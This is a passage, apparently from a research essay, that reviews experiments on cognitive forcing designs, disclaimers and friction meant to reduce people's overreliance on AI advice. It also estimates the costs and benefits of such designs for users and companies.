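PaperTrail's average usability rating was 4.48, compared with 5.05 for ordinary citations. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing or typing gibberish and others because slow responses had kept them from using the information. The second group would probably have rated the tool poorly, so the true gap may be larger.

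### Decide first, wait or ask

PaperTrail let people ignore the evidence. A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people stop and think before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with a simulated AI, before chatbots were common. They analysed results from 199 Americans, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. The AI identified the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. One design made people decide before they saw its advice, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. Other participants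 either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs also raised the overall score across all meals by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals would alone have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points. This implies that when the AI was right, people with forcing designs chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice immediately.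 These are rough estimates from rounded and adjusted averages, but they suggest that forcing also made people reject some good advice.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds for the experiment's best-known conclusion, that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, people were about as willing to use the forcing designs often (3.62 out of 5) as the ordinary ones (3.78), and chance could explain the difference. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The three forcing designs didn't clearly differ from one another in performance or ratings, so the results don't support ranking them.

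The conclusion rests mainly on a correlation. People who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This could happen even if the design had no effect, because people who like AI may both rate it highly and accept its mistakes.

The evidence is stronger among people who enjoy mental effort, a trait that psychologists call "need for cognition". Among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, forcing designs cut overreliance from 77% to 57%, but these participants also liked the designs less (3.44, compared with 3.75) and trusted the AI less when they used them. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance, and liking didn't clearly change.

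### Forcing people to think about a chatbot's answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested similar ideas with GPT-4o's advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Their 400 participants answered hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and guessed how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, so the experiment measures what other designs add once people have already thought about the question.

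Some participants saw plain advice. For others, it ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group got an "implicit answer", which argued for one option without naming it, or set out a calculation for the beans without the last step. A fourth group saw colour highlighting, with results on the logic questions much like those for the implicit answer. The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

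| Advice | Followed it when wrong | Rejected it when right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

The implicit answer reduced overreliance the most. Underreliance rose by 8 points, though that could be chance. The increase in underreliance was clearer in the bean task. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people who saw plain advice ignored it 9% of the time when it would have improved their guess, compared with 33% for people who saw the implicit answer. The implicit answer also led people to ignore unhelpful advice more often, 43% of the time instead of 15%. Many seem to have skipped the final sum and kept their own guess.

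Rejecting wrong advice helps only if the person has a better answer. Participants answered just 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own, and none of the designs clearly improved their final scores.

Surprisingly, the disclaimer was the only design that improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice on the logic questions, and it took people little extra time. It was less successful on the bean task, and the researchers doubt that it would keep working after people had seen it many times. It also appeared inside each answer, unlike the small notices at the edge of a chatbot's screen.

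All three designs led people to rate the advice as less helpful. The implicit answer also took much longer to use. In the bean task, people spent nearly twice as long on it as on plain advice, relative to the time they took to make their first guess.

An interface can ask users questions about an answer instead of delaying or withholding it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would happen if its most important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

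People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. But neither group differed clearly from people who answered no questions. A second analysis in the paper, however, links the assumptions question to less accurate reviews. It also reverses the difference between drafts with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded its outcome backwards. People rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't clearly reduce overreliance. People can therefore rate a demanding design as highly as an easy one, and their ratings don't show whether it works.

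Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared an ordinary chatbot with six obstructive ones. One required prompts of at least 20 words. Another blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, and another replied only with questions. All six made short writing tasks slower and harder for the 24 participants, but also made them feel that the writing was more their own. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

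Chen and Gero found that an obstacle was useful when people put effort into their writing, but merely annoying when they put it into getting around the obstacle. The researchers had already dropped designs with long waits because the waits risked feeling like a punishment during a quick exchange.

### Three hundred waits for one wasted trip

Suppose a chatbot made the woman with the recycling wait 30 seconds for every answer, and that this cut the share of wrong answers she accepted by 16 percentage points, as forcing did in the meals experiment. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the waits would prevent one mistake in about 310 answers (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.16)). She would wait more than two and a half hours to avoid one wasted 30-minute trip, so she would be right to dislike the design.

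If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, the waits would prevent one mistake in about 31 answers, so she would wait about 16 minutes to save 30. The design would save her time overall, but she might still dislike it because she would notice every wait and might never know which trip it had saved her.

The calculation overstates how much waiting would help the woman. Extra thought can help someone judge a meal, but a pause would help her only if she used it to look up the hours. For questions of fact, a design has to prompt a search or supply the evidence, as Liao and Sundar's verification button did.

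A company that used A/B tests or other methods to choose designs by satisfaction or speed would tend to reject most of the ones in this section. Implicit answers were slower and seemed less helpful, PaperTrail was harder to use, and Chen and Gero's obstacles all added work. This would be true whether the company's chatbot was wrong 2% of the time or 20%, because those measures reflect the added time but not the consequences of errors that users avoid by checking. This is an inference from small experiments, mostly with paid participants. A trial in a real product could find a larger effect, because annoyed customers can leave, or a smaller one, because people get used to a design.

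The design a company picks also depends on what it measures. A company that counted visits to sources would have picked He and Liu's collapsible list, while one that wanted to keep users on the page would have picked the hover card.

### When people accept a check

User ratings matter less when someone other than the user chooses the tool. A hospital can require its doctors to record their own judgement before they see an AI's, and it has good reason to consider this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a language model, and they were right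 for the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Even so, the result suggests that a hospital can't rely on expertise alone to catch errors.

Requiring people to stop and think doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. *Who Does What?* warns that such designs can even make people defer more to a machine, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. According to research cited in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could hinder them when they had enough. An employer that requires staff to decide before consulting a model may therefore also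 have to give them more time.

People whose work depends on accuracy sometimes welcome a demanding tool. Most of the NASA participants saw the value of PaperTrail despite its faults, and some invited the researchers to present it more widely in the organisation. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had worked with the assumptions question, with the what-if question and without either. Six liked the assumptions question best, four preferred the what-if question and only one preferred having no question. Several said the questions gave them a way to start reviewing a long draft. The participants were paid by the hour for the review, though, so they had little reason to mind an extra step.

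Designers can also make checking easy enough that they don't have to force it on users. In January, participants with hover cards could see what a source was without leaving the text, and they often returned to writing straight after citing it. They did not rate trust and satisfaction clearly lower than people with the collapsible list did. In the experiment by Law and colleagues, pointing at a figure revealed the steps behind it, and people became better at noticing errors. Both designs depend on evidence that fits in a small box. PaperTrail drew its evidence from four long papers, and one participant found the result "cluttered" on a laptop.

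A product could also interrupt users only when an answer is doubtful. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, partly because they expect people to resist it otherwise. In the earlier example, a label flagged 20 of 100 answers. Of those, 12 were wrong, as were 8 of the 80 it didn't flag. Under the same assumptions about waiting as before, pausing on the flagged answers would take the user 10 minutes and save her about 58, while pausing on the other 80 would take 40 minutes and save about 38.
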